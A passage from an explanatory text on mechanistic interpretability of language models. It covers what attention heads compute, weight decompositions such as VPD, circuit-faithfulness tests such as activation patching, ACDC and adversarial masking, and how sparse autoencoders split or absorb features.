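The attention half of each layer has no neurons, so the dispute about polysemantic neurons doesn't cover it. Its built-in parts are heads, and a model has far fewer heads than neurons. The small transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 24 heads and 12,288 MLP neurons. Each head is much larger than a neuron and large enough to perform more than one function, and several heads can share a function.

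### What a head computes

A head has four weight matrices. W_Q turns the stream at the current token into a short vector called the query, and W_K turns the stream at each token the head can attend to into a key. The score is the product of the two. If x_i is the stream at the current token i and x_j is the stream at token j, then

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

The head divides the scores by a constant and applies the softmax function, which raises e to each score and divides by the total. This gives attention weights A_ij that add up to 1. The other two matrices determine what the head copies:

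output(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head performs two separable operations. The query–key (QK) part determines which positions the head attends to, and the value–output (OV) part determines what it copies from them.

Consider an invented example in which the text is "the cats sleep" and the stream has three numbers per token. The first is 1 for a noun, the second is 1 for a verb, and the third is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one. Let W_Q be (0, 3, 0) and W_K be (1, 0, 0). Then W_Qᵀ W_K has a single non-zero entry, so the score is 3 times the current token's verb entry times the other token's noun entry. Let W_O W_V copy the third number.

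| Token | Stream | Score from "sleep" | Attention weight | Copied to "sleep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 4.5% | 0 |
| cats | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 91% | 0.91 |
| sleep | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 4.5% | 0 |

The stream at "sleep" becomes (0, 1, 0.91), so the verb's position records that its subject is plural. With "cat" instead of "cats", the attention weights would be the same and the head would copy −0.91.

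### The case for heads

The heads in a layer run in parallel, each with its own softmax, and the layer's output is the sum of theirs, so the boundary between heads is a real feature of the computation. The individual entries of a query depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because in the basic design rotating a head's queries and keys together doesn't change any score.

Some heads also have jobs that are easy to describe. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before, and it relies on a previous-token head. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. At "Sally", a previous-token head records in the stream that the preceding token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches the key at "Sally", which carries this record. The head then attends to "Sally"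 and copies it, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

In small attention-only transformers, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only when the model had at least two layers. In a one-layer model, the key at "Sally" is computed from "Sally" alone, so it contains no information about the word before it. Such a model can learn only that an earlier token and the current one together make some next token more likely.

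Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found induction heads throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku. Heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. In one poem, a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query-side feature is an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature is a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would. The two kinds of head differ only in how loosely the QK part matches, so a single description covers both.

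### One head with several jobs

Other heads are harder to sum up. Gurnee and colleagues had studied a head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to an earlier one. Luger and colleagues found that, in ordinary text, the same head also links the parts of split words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of years. For example, the tokenizer splits 1776 into 1 and 776, and the head attends from 776 to 1. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours.

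An attention head's job can have unexpected limits even when the job has a name. The feature-level explanation of how the head handles calendar years suggested a range of 1000 to 1999, but when the team tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

A neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has several meanings, other neurons are needed to tell them apart. A head writes along many directions, so it can do unrelated jobs and keep their results distinct on its own. Luger and colleagues point out that a polysemantic head is therefore not in itself evidence of superposition, and they don't know whether this head involves it.

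A head that appears to do several jobs may also be doing only one. Another head in the same model selects the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples of ordinary text where it is most active are multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it. The features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content point in nearly perpendicular directions in the stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general job, but they don't have a description of that job precise enough to test on every example.

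### One job across several heads

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tested induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a prompt about visiting Aunt Sally. The heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of these heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

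They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later one makes up for it. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. An induction head could therefore look unimportant when it alone is removed, as happened with the neurons for words after "an".

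### A score as a sum over pairs of pieces

VPD, the method that splits weight matrices into rank-one pieces, does not start from heads. The query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, so a single piece can span several heads. It reads the stream along one direction V and writes a vector U, and each head receives its own slice of U. Apart from what the remainders contribute, the score in head h is

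score_h(i, j) = Σ (V_c · x_i) × (U_c^h · U_k^h) × (V_k · x_j)

where c runs over the query pieces and k over the key pieces. Each term multiplies three numbers: how strongly the current token activates the query piece, how well the two pieces match in that head, and how strongly the other token activates the key piece.

In an invented example, the current token is "is" and the other is "it". Two pairs of pieces match, and all other pairs have a match of zero.

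| Pair | Product of activations | Match in head A | Adds to A's score | Match in head B | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces active on every token | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| "To be" and "it" | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 6.5 | | 2.6 |

The same two pairs explain both scores, but the second pair dominates in head A and the first in head B.

The match can also depend on the distance between tokens. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If two slices line up when the tokens are one apart, and each further token turns one of them by 30 degrees, their match falls from 1 to 0.87, 0.5 and 0 at distances of two, three and four tokens. Two pieces that are active on every token can therefore still match most strongly when the tokens are adjacent. Real models combine many rotation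 speeds, so the match doesn't simply return to its peak after a full turn.

### Looking back in layer 1

Bushnaq and colleagues focused on layer 1, the second of the model's four layers. Its six heads share 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 possible pairs. Head 1 is the clearest previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but several other heads also attend to that token.

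This comes from query piece 316 and key piece 329, the two pieces that matter on nearly every token. Both have their largest weights in head 1 and substantial weights in other heads. Their match is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

The team then removed query pieces one at a time. Removing piece 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. Deleting only the term for the pair 316–329 from the scores also destroyed attention to recent tokens, so the behaviour depends on the pair and not just on the query piece.

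That distinction matters because query piece 316 has a second partner, key piece 119, which is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words, and matters on 16% of tokens. Their match is strongest at longer distances in almost every head, and it directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Head 4 attends to boundaries far back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to ones only a few tokens back. Query piece 316 therefore contributes to two behaviours, depending on which key piece it matches.

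These experiments are good evidence that the heads share a signal for attending to the previous token, but weaker evidence that they carry out one computation together. If each head had learned previous-token attention separately but happened to read its query along the same direction, the six pieces would still add up to a single rank-one piece. VPD's penalties would favour that single piece if all six mattered at nearly every token. Heads in the same layer also can't affect one another, so deleting the pair from one head would leave the other five attending as before.

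The heads seem to copy different information. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the parts of the stream the heads read for copying overlap about as much as random matrices do, or slightly less. The parts they write to overlap about as much as random ones, or slightly more. These differences from chance are small, but they fit a simple explanation. Each head can read only 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads attending to the same token can copy more information from it than one could.

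### "It" followed by "is"

Most of the layer's attention scores involve at least one piece that is nearly always active. Query piece 308 is more selective. It is active on verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but usually affects the output only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier. This is because a query piece can affect the output only by changing where a head attends, which requires a matching key piece.

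The query piece has two strong matches. The first is key piece 218, which is active on "it". Together they detect "it" followed by a form of "to be" or a similar verb, but not "he is" or "they are". The second is key piece 485, which overlaps with 218 because it is most active on "there" and less so on "here" and "it". The value pieces, which copy information, also overlap, and four of them are especially likely to matter alongside either key piece. The model may distinguish phrases like "it is" and "there is" because they tend to lead to different kinds of text.

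The detector is crude, since a verb late in a passage may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for the detector is less direct than the removal tests for previous-token attention, because it comes from where the pieces matter and how strongly they match. The pieces interact most strongly in head 3, weakly in head 5 and almost not at all elsewhere. Someone who studied whole heads could have found most of this behaviour in head 3, but would still have had to separate it from the head's other functions.

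Bushnaq and colleagues call such behaviours distributed. They reserve "attention head superposition" for a layer that spreads computations over a smaller number of heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are in superposition across heads, but in May 2026 they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They want to find a behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. Previous-token attention does not qualify, because it is easy to see in individual heads.

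### Explaining scores with features

The same algebra works with learned features. A score is linear in the stream at each of its two tokens, so if the stream is written as a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and for the part of the stream the features don't capture. Kamath and colleagues used this to add an explanation of why a head attends where it does to attribution graphs, which had previously shown only what the head moved.

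They also had to work out which heads carried each connection. In a model with ten heads per layer, a signal that crosses five layers and passes through one head or none in each has 11⁵, or about 161,000, possible routes. The team avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the stream at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one attention layer. However, this makes connections through the MLP layers nonlinear, and they may hold only for the prompt in question.

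Researchers needed to know which attention heads carried the signal to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow or red. It answers "Yes" for yellow and "No" for red. In both cases, broadly similar features at "banana" fed the features behind the answer, and the differences between them did not explain why the answers differed, but the signal passed through different heads. Features for "banana" and "yellow" raised the scores of one set, which the researchers call concordance heads, and lowered the scores of another, the discordance heads. Features for "banana" and "red" had the opposite effect.

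When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from the first set to the second and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could change the answer. The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. This strongly supports treating heads as meaningful parts, since a list of active features would not have shown the step that distinguishes the two answers.

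Features can in turn explain attention that looks senseless from the tokens. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends to things that don't belong together. They used 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. But in a text about Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The pattern is less consistent on ordinary text, so attending to mismatches is probably only part of what the head does.

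A sum over features explains one token's score, but the head's attention to that token also depends on the other tokens' scores. In the example with "the cats sleep", "cats" received 91% of the attention with a score of 3. If "the" also had a score of 3, "cats" would receive only 49%, although its own score and the explanation for it would be unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the competing scores by hand but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. They also left the effect of position for later work. VPD's pairs do include distance, but the softmax still makes attention depend on the competing scores.

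*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for small groups of directions within a head's query and key spaces. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, it identifies such groups for categories of meaning and for binding (keeping track of which things in a text belong together). One can then calculate each group's contribution to the attention score.

### Substitutes for the attention layer

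nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, replaces the queries and keys in every layer of GPT-2 with the output of two transcoders. One learns query features and the other key features, with about 10 to 20 active per token, and they train to reproduce every head's attention pattern. Each feature has a separate output vector for each head, so it can span heads much as a VPD piece does. With 15 active features on each side, a head's score is a sum over 225 pairs, plus terms for the biases. That is short enough to read, but as with any transcoder, the features may not be the ones that GPT-2 uses.

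Other methods focus on the outputs of attention. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers in models of up to 2 billion parameters. It found latents for induction and for short-range and long-range context, and used them to survey every head in GPT-2 Small. Anthropic introduced multi-token transcoders in April 2025, and Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) followed that year. Neuronpedia now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa units with MLP transcoders and list the pairs of features that contribute to each unit's attention.

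| Method | Where its attention patterns come from |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder on attention outputs | The original model; the autoencoder only sees the result |
| Multi-token transcoder | For each latent, a weighted mix of the original heads' patterns |
| Lorsa | New query and key weights, shared by groups of units |

In all three methods, each unit writes along a single direction. This can separate a head's unrelated jobs, and it can also combine into one unit a job spread over several heads, provided that the job's result lies along one direction. Luger and colleagues point out that this is a drawback for jobs like copying. An induction head can copy almost any token, so these methods have to split its copying into many units, although one rule describes them all. The query–key side of these units can also remain as complicated as that of an ordinary head.

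### What is left of the head

The attention head is still a unit of computation because each head has its own softmax. VPD's pairs and nuppal's features still need a separate score for every head, and the banana question shows that the route a signal takes can matter as much as the features at either end. Labels such as "the line-width head" are less reliable because they usually come from one task, and the head may do broader or unrelated things on other text.

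Luger and colleagues expect the right units to be roughly like heads, perhaps with fewer dimensions or a different nonlinear function. They propose trying to split the line-width head into three smaller heads, one each for years, split words and line breaks, and checking whether together they reproduce the original's output. For a behaviour spread over several heads, the equivalent test would be to build one unit that reproduces their joint effect. The previous-token heads in Bushnaq and colleagues' model would probably be hard to combine this way, because they attend to the same position but copy different information.

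## Whether a decomposition matches the real computation

If three small heads together reproduced the output of the line-width head, that would support splitting it, but it would not prove that the original head works that way. Different mechanisms can give the same outputs, as the two XOR networks do. Researchers have several tests for whether a decomposition matches the network's mechanism or only reproduces its outputs. A decomposition can easily pass one of these tests and completely fail a stricter one.

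### A decomposition that gets every output right

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a lookup table that has one made-up part for each training example and reproduces every output. Its parts do not sum to the network's weights, but anyone can fix that by including one more part equal to the difference and declaring that this part is never needed.

A network with a single weight shows why a decomposition with one made-up part per training example explains nothing. Suppose the weight is 2, so the network doubles its input, and the training examples are 1 and 3. Each example's part must also be a weight of 2 to give the right output. These two parts sum to 4, so an extra part of −2 is needed to recover the original weight. On the input 1, keeping only the first part gives the correct output, 2. Restoring the second part, which supposedly doesn't matter for this input, raises the weight to 4 and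 the output to 4. The decomposition represents doubling, a single general operation, as a separate part for each example. VPD excludes such decompositions by requiring that unneeded parts be removable in any combination.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Most tests of circuits are weaker than this. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies one part's activation from one run into the other. A much-studied prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the apple, so the answer is "John". If copying one head's activation from the second run into the first makes the model answer "John", that head carries information the model uses to choose between the names.

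A value copied from a second prompt is one the model really produces, whereas setting a part to zero may put the model in a state it never reaches. But the result depends on which second prompt is used. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that replacing a name with a random one changes the task to choosing the right person over a stranger.

To test a whole circuit, researchers patch everything outside it. Mueller and colleagues score the result as

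faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the lead of the right answer over the second prompt's answer, and "nothing" means that every part has been patched. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything patched and 2 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

Patching parts one by one is slow, so *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a program that automates it. ACDC treats the model as a graph of attention heads and MLP layers and works back from the output towards the input. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from the other prompt and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits, but the original paper reports recovering most of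 one.

ACDC can miss redundant parts of a model. Suppose two heads both copy "Mary" and either alone is enough. ACDC deletes the first one it reaches and then has to keep the other. The circuit it returns works but includes only one of the two heads.

Causal scrubbing also tests what each part is supposed to mean. The researcher states a hypothesis, then replaces a part's activation with its value on another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should be preserved. Suppose someone thinks that h1 in the counting network registers only whether any input is on. Then replacing its value on (1, 1) with its value on (1, 0) should not change the output. But the output changes from 0 to −1, so the hypothesis is wrong. Ordinary patching could have shown that h1 matters without correcting the mistake about what it represents.

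These tests all substitute particular values, and the choice of values affects the result. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. VPD's random masks cover more cases, and its adversarial masks provide the strictest of these tests.

### Networks whose algorithm is known

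In an ordinary model, nobody knows the right circuit, so a test can only compare behaviour. Researchers have therefore built networks with known circuits. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. ACDC fully recovered the circuits of toy networks of this kind when it replaced activations with zeros. However, compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench instead trains networks to follow a chosen circuit, so the weights are more natural and the circuit is still known.

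Mueller and colleagues trained a model in this way on the task with Mary and John and used it to check circuit-finding methods. They also ran the methods on ordinary language models, including GPT-2 small. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Method | Score on the known circuit (1 is best) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
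| Estimating the effect from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, substituting average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Training a mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |

The first score is the chance that a method ranks a connection from the real circuit above one from outside it. The second is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across circuits of many sizes. Faithfulness above 1 also counts as a fault, because a circuit that outperforms the model doesn't describe it accurately.

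Five of the methods come within 0.03 of GPT-2's behaviour, but their scores on the known circuit range from 0.28 to 0.81. The method that substitutes averages did much worse on behaviour but came second on the known circuit. The two columns come from different models, so the comparison is imperfect, but a good score on behaviour evidently doesn't guarantee the right connections. Exact patching did worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each connection separately, which can mislead when several matter jointly.

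The benchmark also tests hypotheses about inner components. Someone who adds 17 and 25 the way schools teach carries a 1, while adding 30 and 47 involves no carry. If a model stores the carry somewhere, copying that stored value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method, at its best layer, made Llama 3.1 8B give the predicted answer 65% of the time. Either the model doesn't always use the school method, or the search didn't find all of the stored carry.

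That method trains its directions to fit the hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues found that supervised methods like this did best overall, and that the latents of sparse autoencoders were no better than the raw entries of the activation vector. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two approaches worked well in a follow-up competition: combining several circuit-finding methods, and filtering out parts whose effect on the model's behaviour was unstable.

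### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues compared several tests on the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", their small transformer gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the weight pieces behind this prediction, they first trained a mask to keep as few pieces as possible while the model still predicted "her". The mask kept six. When they also required the prediction to survive random and adversarial masking of the pieces it left out, it kept 150.

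The six pieces form two paths. Four carry the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost", through the first MLP layer and the last attention layer. The other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun as the next word. Removing the last piece of the first path from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", as expected from this account. The six pieces also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

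| Circuit | Only the circuit kept | Other pieces at random strengths | Other pieces at the worst strengths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Both circuits would have passed the first two tests. Only the adversarial test distinguishes them, even though its optimiser took just four steps. Choosing the pieces with random masks did not help, since the resulting circuit had 14 pieces and also fell below 0.0005 under attack.

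Bushnaq and colleagues say the six pieces don't suppress other paths that would predict different words. As an invented example, suppose the circuit adds 2 to the score of "her", and the only other candidate is "the". Outside the circuit, one piece adds 5 to the score of "the" and another subtracts 4 from it.

| Piece that adds 5 to "the" | Piece that subtracts 4 from "the" | Score of "the" | Probability of "her" |
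|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 73% |
| off | off | 0 | 88% |
| half | half | 0.5 | 82% |
| on | off | 5 | 5% |

The top row is the whole model. The model needs the second outside piece to counteract the first. Because switching both off makes "her" more likely, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the rest of the model only interferes. The six real pieces also gave "her" a higher probability than the whole model did, which should have been a warning.

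The 150-piece circuit includes far more of what the prediction depends on, but it still loses some probability under attack. Bushnaq and colleagues do not try to explain the whole circuit. They also built a similar 160-piece circuit for "The prince lost his crown", and 95 of the 150 pieces in the princess circuit appear in it at the same positions.

Small circuits can still suggest ideas worth testing. The six-piece circuit for the prince carries information about him through pieces that are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran it on the sentence about the princess, it predicted "his". This suggests the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something marks the subject as female.

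Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same fault in any search for subnetworks that uses masking without an adversary. That would include the masks that Csordás and colleagues trained and the pruning that Gao and colleagues used. Drori's nonsense task supports this concern, because pruning assembled a working circuit for something the model had never learned. These methods can show that a set of parts is enough to produce an answer, but they don't reliably show how much of the model takes part in producing it.

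Pruning a circuit can also make later ablation tests misleading. On the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the second attention layer's output pieces at "v" from the full model cuts this to 0.015. Removing them from the 158-piece circuit for this prediction, with the rest of the model switched off, leaves the probability at about 1. A researcher who ran the test only inside the circuit would conclude that these pieces don't affect the prediction.

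### How much of the model survives

These circuits concern single predictions. To test a decomposition over ordinary text, researchers usually replace the model with its decomposition and measure how much the loss rises. VPD's results depend on which pieces researchers keep.

| What stays in the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
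| Needed pieces, with the others turned down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a rise of only 0.01 is equivalent to removing almost a fifth of the training compute. The rise of 0.31 in the bottom row lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 27%.

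Removing the pieces labeled unneeded raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so the label is only approximately correct. The result is still respectable by the field's standards. The only comparison Bushnaq and colleagues know of is a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents. When its output replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The comparison is loose, because this percentage also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

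For transcoders, the 50% agreement on the most likely next token was measured on Anthropic's 18-layer research model, not on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had 235 active latents per token and the research model's had 88. These figures give little reason to expect the Haiku replacement to agree with Haiku more than half the time, though errors in two different models are hard to compare.

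Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the local replacement model responds to changes as the original model does. The two match exactly on an undisturbed prompt, so they disturbed both in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The directions agreed less over further layers, and the sizes of the effects could differ drastically. Larger dictionaries matched the direction slightly less well, although they reconstruct activations better. The results were more encouraging for individual latents. On 20 prompts, the influence that a graph assigned to one latent over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first.

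### A transcoder that memorises

Transcoders can also learn the wrong mechanism, and Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how training can lead them to it. The layer to explain takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned this solution, with one latent for the positive values of each number and one for the negative values. Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs the same vector, p, which has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra latent that detects p and outputs p, although the layer itself processes p like any other input.

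The sparsity penalty encourages the memorised solution, which uses one latent on p instead of the three that the correct solution uses. Suppose this extra latent adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes any positive result to all three places. On p, the sum is 3, so it writes (1, 1, 1), which is correct. On (1, 1, 0.9), it writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the real layer returns (1, 1, 0.9). Changing the third input has changed the first two outputs, which never happens in the real layer.

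Olah used this difference to look for a fix. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. When training also penalised differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, the memorising latent disappeared, though some other latents remained slightly distorted. The fix may be harder to apply to language models. A transcoder could learn to manipulate its Jacobian, and if the model uses superposition, some of the Jacobian is interference that a good explanation should leave out. Olah describes the note as very preliminary.

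A transcoder can go wrong even on a simple layer that it has enough latents to describe correctly. Training a separate transcoder for each layer at least limits the error, because the transcoders have to match the original model after every layer. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that separate transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen latents, while a cross-layer transcoder reduced that path to latents in the first layer.

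The cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read, but it leaves out an interaction that the separate transcoders showed, in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other through the layers. If this interaction also happens in the model, the cross-layer graph describes the wrong mechanism.

### How strict the adversary should be

An adversarial test detects mechanisms that work only under favourable conditions, but a strong enough adversary can probably break any useful decomposition. In a model with superposition, idle circuits leave small traces that normally cancel. The adversary can exploit these traces to break the decomposition without finding a real fault.

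VPD's finished decomposition does not withstand a long attack. The table gives the divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's, where 0 means they are identical.

| Steps taken by the optimiser | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored its input and gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model does far worse than this because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. The optimiser caused this by changing only the remainder and pieces that VPD had marked as at least partly removable.

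The optimiser also had to use the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch, so noise in any one text probably doesn't fully explain the figures. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and think much better results are possible. They consider their optimiser primitive and suggest directing it towards more realistic combinations, such as the pieces that other texts in the same batch need.

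They answer the objection by letting the intended use set the standard. Suppose someone wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the pieces that matter only in texts about biology. The choice of pieces has nothing to do with the noise in a cookery text, so it is very unlikely to be the one combination that ruins the model's predictions there. Even if the edit affected a few texts, it might still be good enough. On this view, a decomposition has to remain accurate under the combinations of removals that people will actually try, on the texts they care about.

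This is reasonable for editing, but harder to apply to explaining the whole network. Combining explanations of thousands of texts will create combinations of pieces that nobody has examined, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for that. Researchers could check this directly by joining the circuits for randomly chosen pairs of texts, then for larger sets, and measuring how often the joint circuit still gives the right output on every text in the set.

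### What an attribution graph leaves out

A circuit could pass all these tests and still not explain how the network computes its output. The VPD circuits for the princess and the brackets are attribution graphs, which show how strongly each part influences later parts but not how to calculate a later part's value from the values of the earlier ones.

Two simple units show the difference. One computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), as in the counting network, and the other multiplies x1 by x2. When both inputs are 1, each unit outputs 1, and a small change in either input changes the output by about as much. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate the influence of a needed piece by multiplying this sensitivity by the piece's activation, which gives 1 for every connection here. The two units therefore have identical graphs. But if the inputs are 2 and 0, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

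Bushnaq and colleagues say that nobody could compute the model's output from their graphs without the model itself. They want a computational graph, an account complete enough to run as a program in the network's place. Transcoders come closer in one respect, because each latent follows a known rule of adding up its inputs and applying a threshold. However, the local replacement model also relies on attention patterns and error terms copied from the original model's run, and these change with every prompt. The graphs are therefore valid only locally, which is why Ameisen and colleagues say their work falls short of the goal.

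For weight pieces, the missing rules are mostly those for how the pieces interact at neurons. If many pieces interacted strongly at each neuron, the rules would be too long to write down, but Bushnaq and colleagues' first measurements suggest that the interactions are simpler than this. They suspect that VPD's training favours simple interactions, because pieces that depend heavily on one another are hard to remove separately.

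## Whether there is one right decomposition

Strict tests can reject decompositions that reproduce a network's outputs by the wrong mechanism, but several different decompositions may still pass. If researchers with different assumptions keep finding the same parts, those parts are probably in the network. If the parts change with the size of a dictionary or its random starting values, the researchers are partly choosing them. Most of the evidence on this comes from sparse autoencoders.

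### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, one broad latent often breaks into several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three latents instead, for letters, digits and encoded text. Both dictionaries describe the model reasonably well, so the number of base64 features it has seems to depend on the size of the dictionary.

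Splitting does little harm when it only adds detail, but with feature absorption, a broad latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a dictionary with one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should activate on "lion", but the specific latent may keep the broad one from activating.

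The sparsity penalty can make a latent stay off for some inputs that have the feature it seems to represent. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for the meaning of "lion", so that "lion" is (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent for each direction uses both latents on "lion". A second dictionary has a lion latent that writes (1, 1) by itself and an L latent that reads along (1, −1), which gives 1 for other words starting with L and 0 for "lion". Both dictionaries reconstruct every word exactly, but training favours the second because it uses only one latent on "lion". Anyone who used its L latent to find words starting with L would miss "lion".

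### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units don't divide further. They trained eight autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small to see whether larger ones approach such a set.

They then added latents from one dictionary to the next smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A latent that carries new information lowers the error, while one that duplicates existing latents usually raises it because the reconstruction then includes the same thing twice. Latents whose direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error. By that criterion, small dictionaries are incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were missing from the smallest, including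 one that responds to "make sure".

A different problem with large dictionaries is that their latents can represent combinations of features instead of individual features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, although the model has only six features.

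Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a large dictionary. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, became a combination of entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's entries picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

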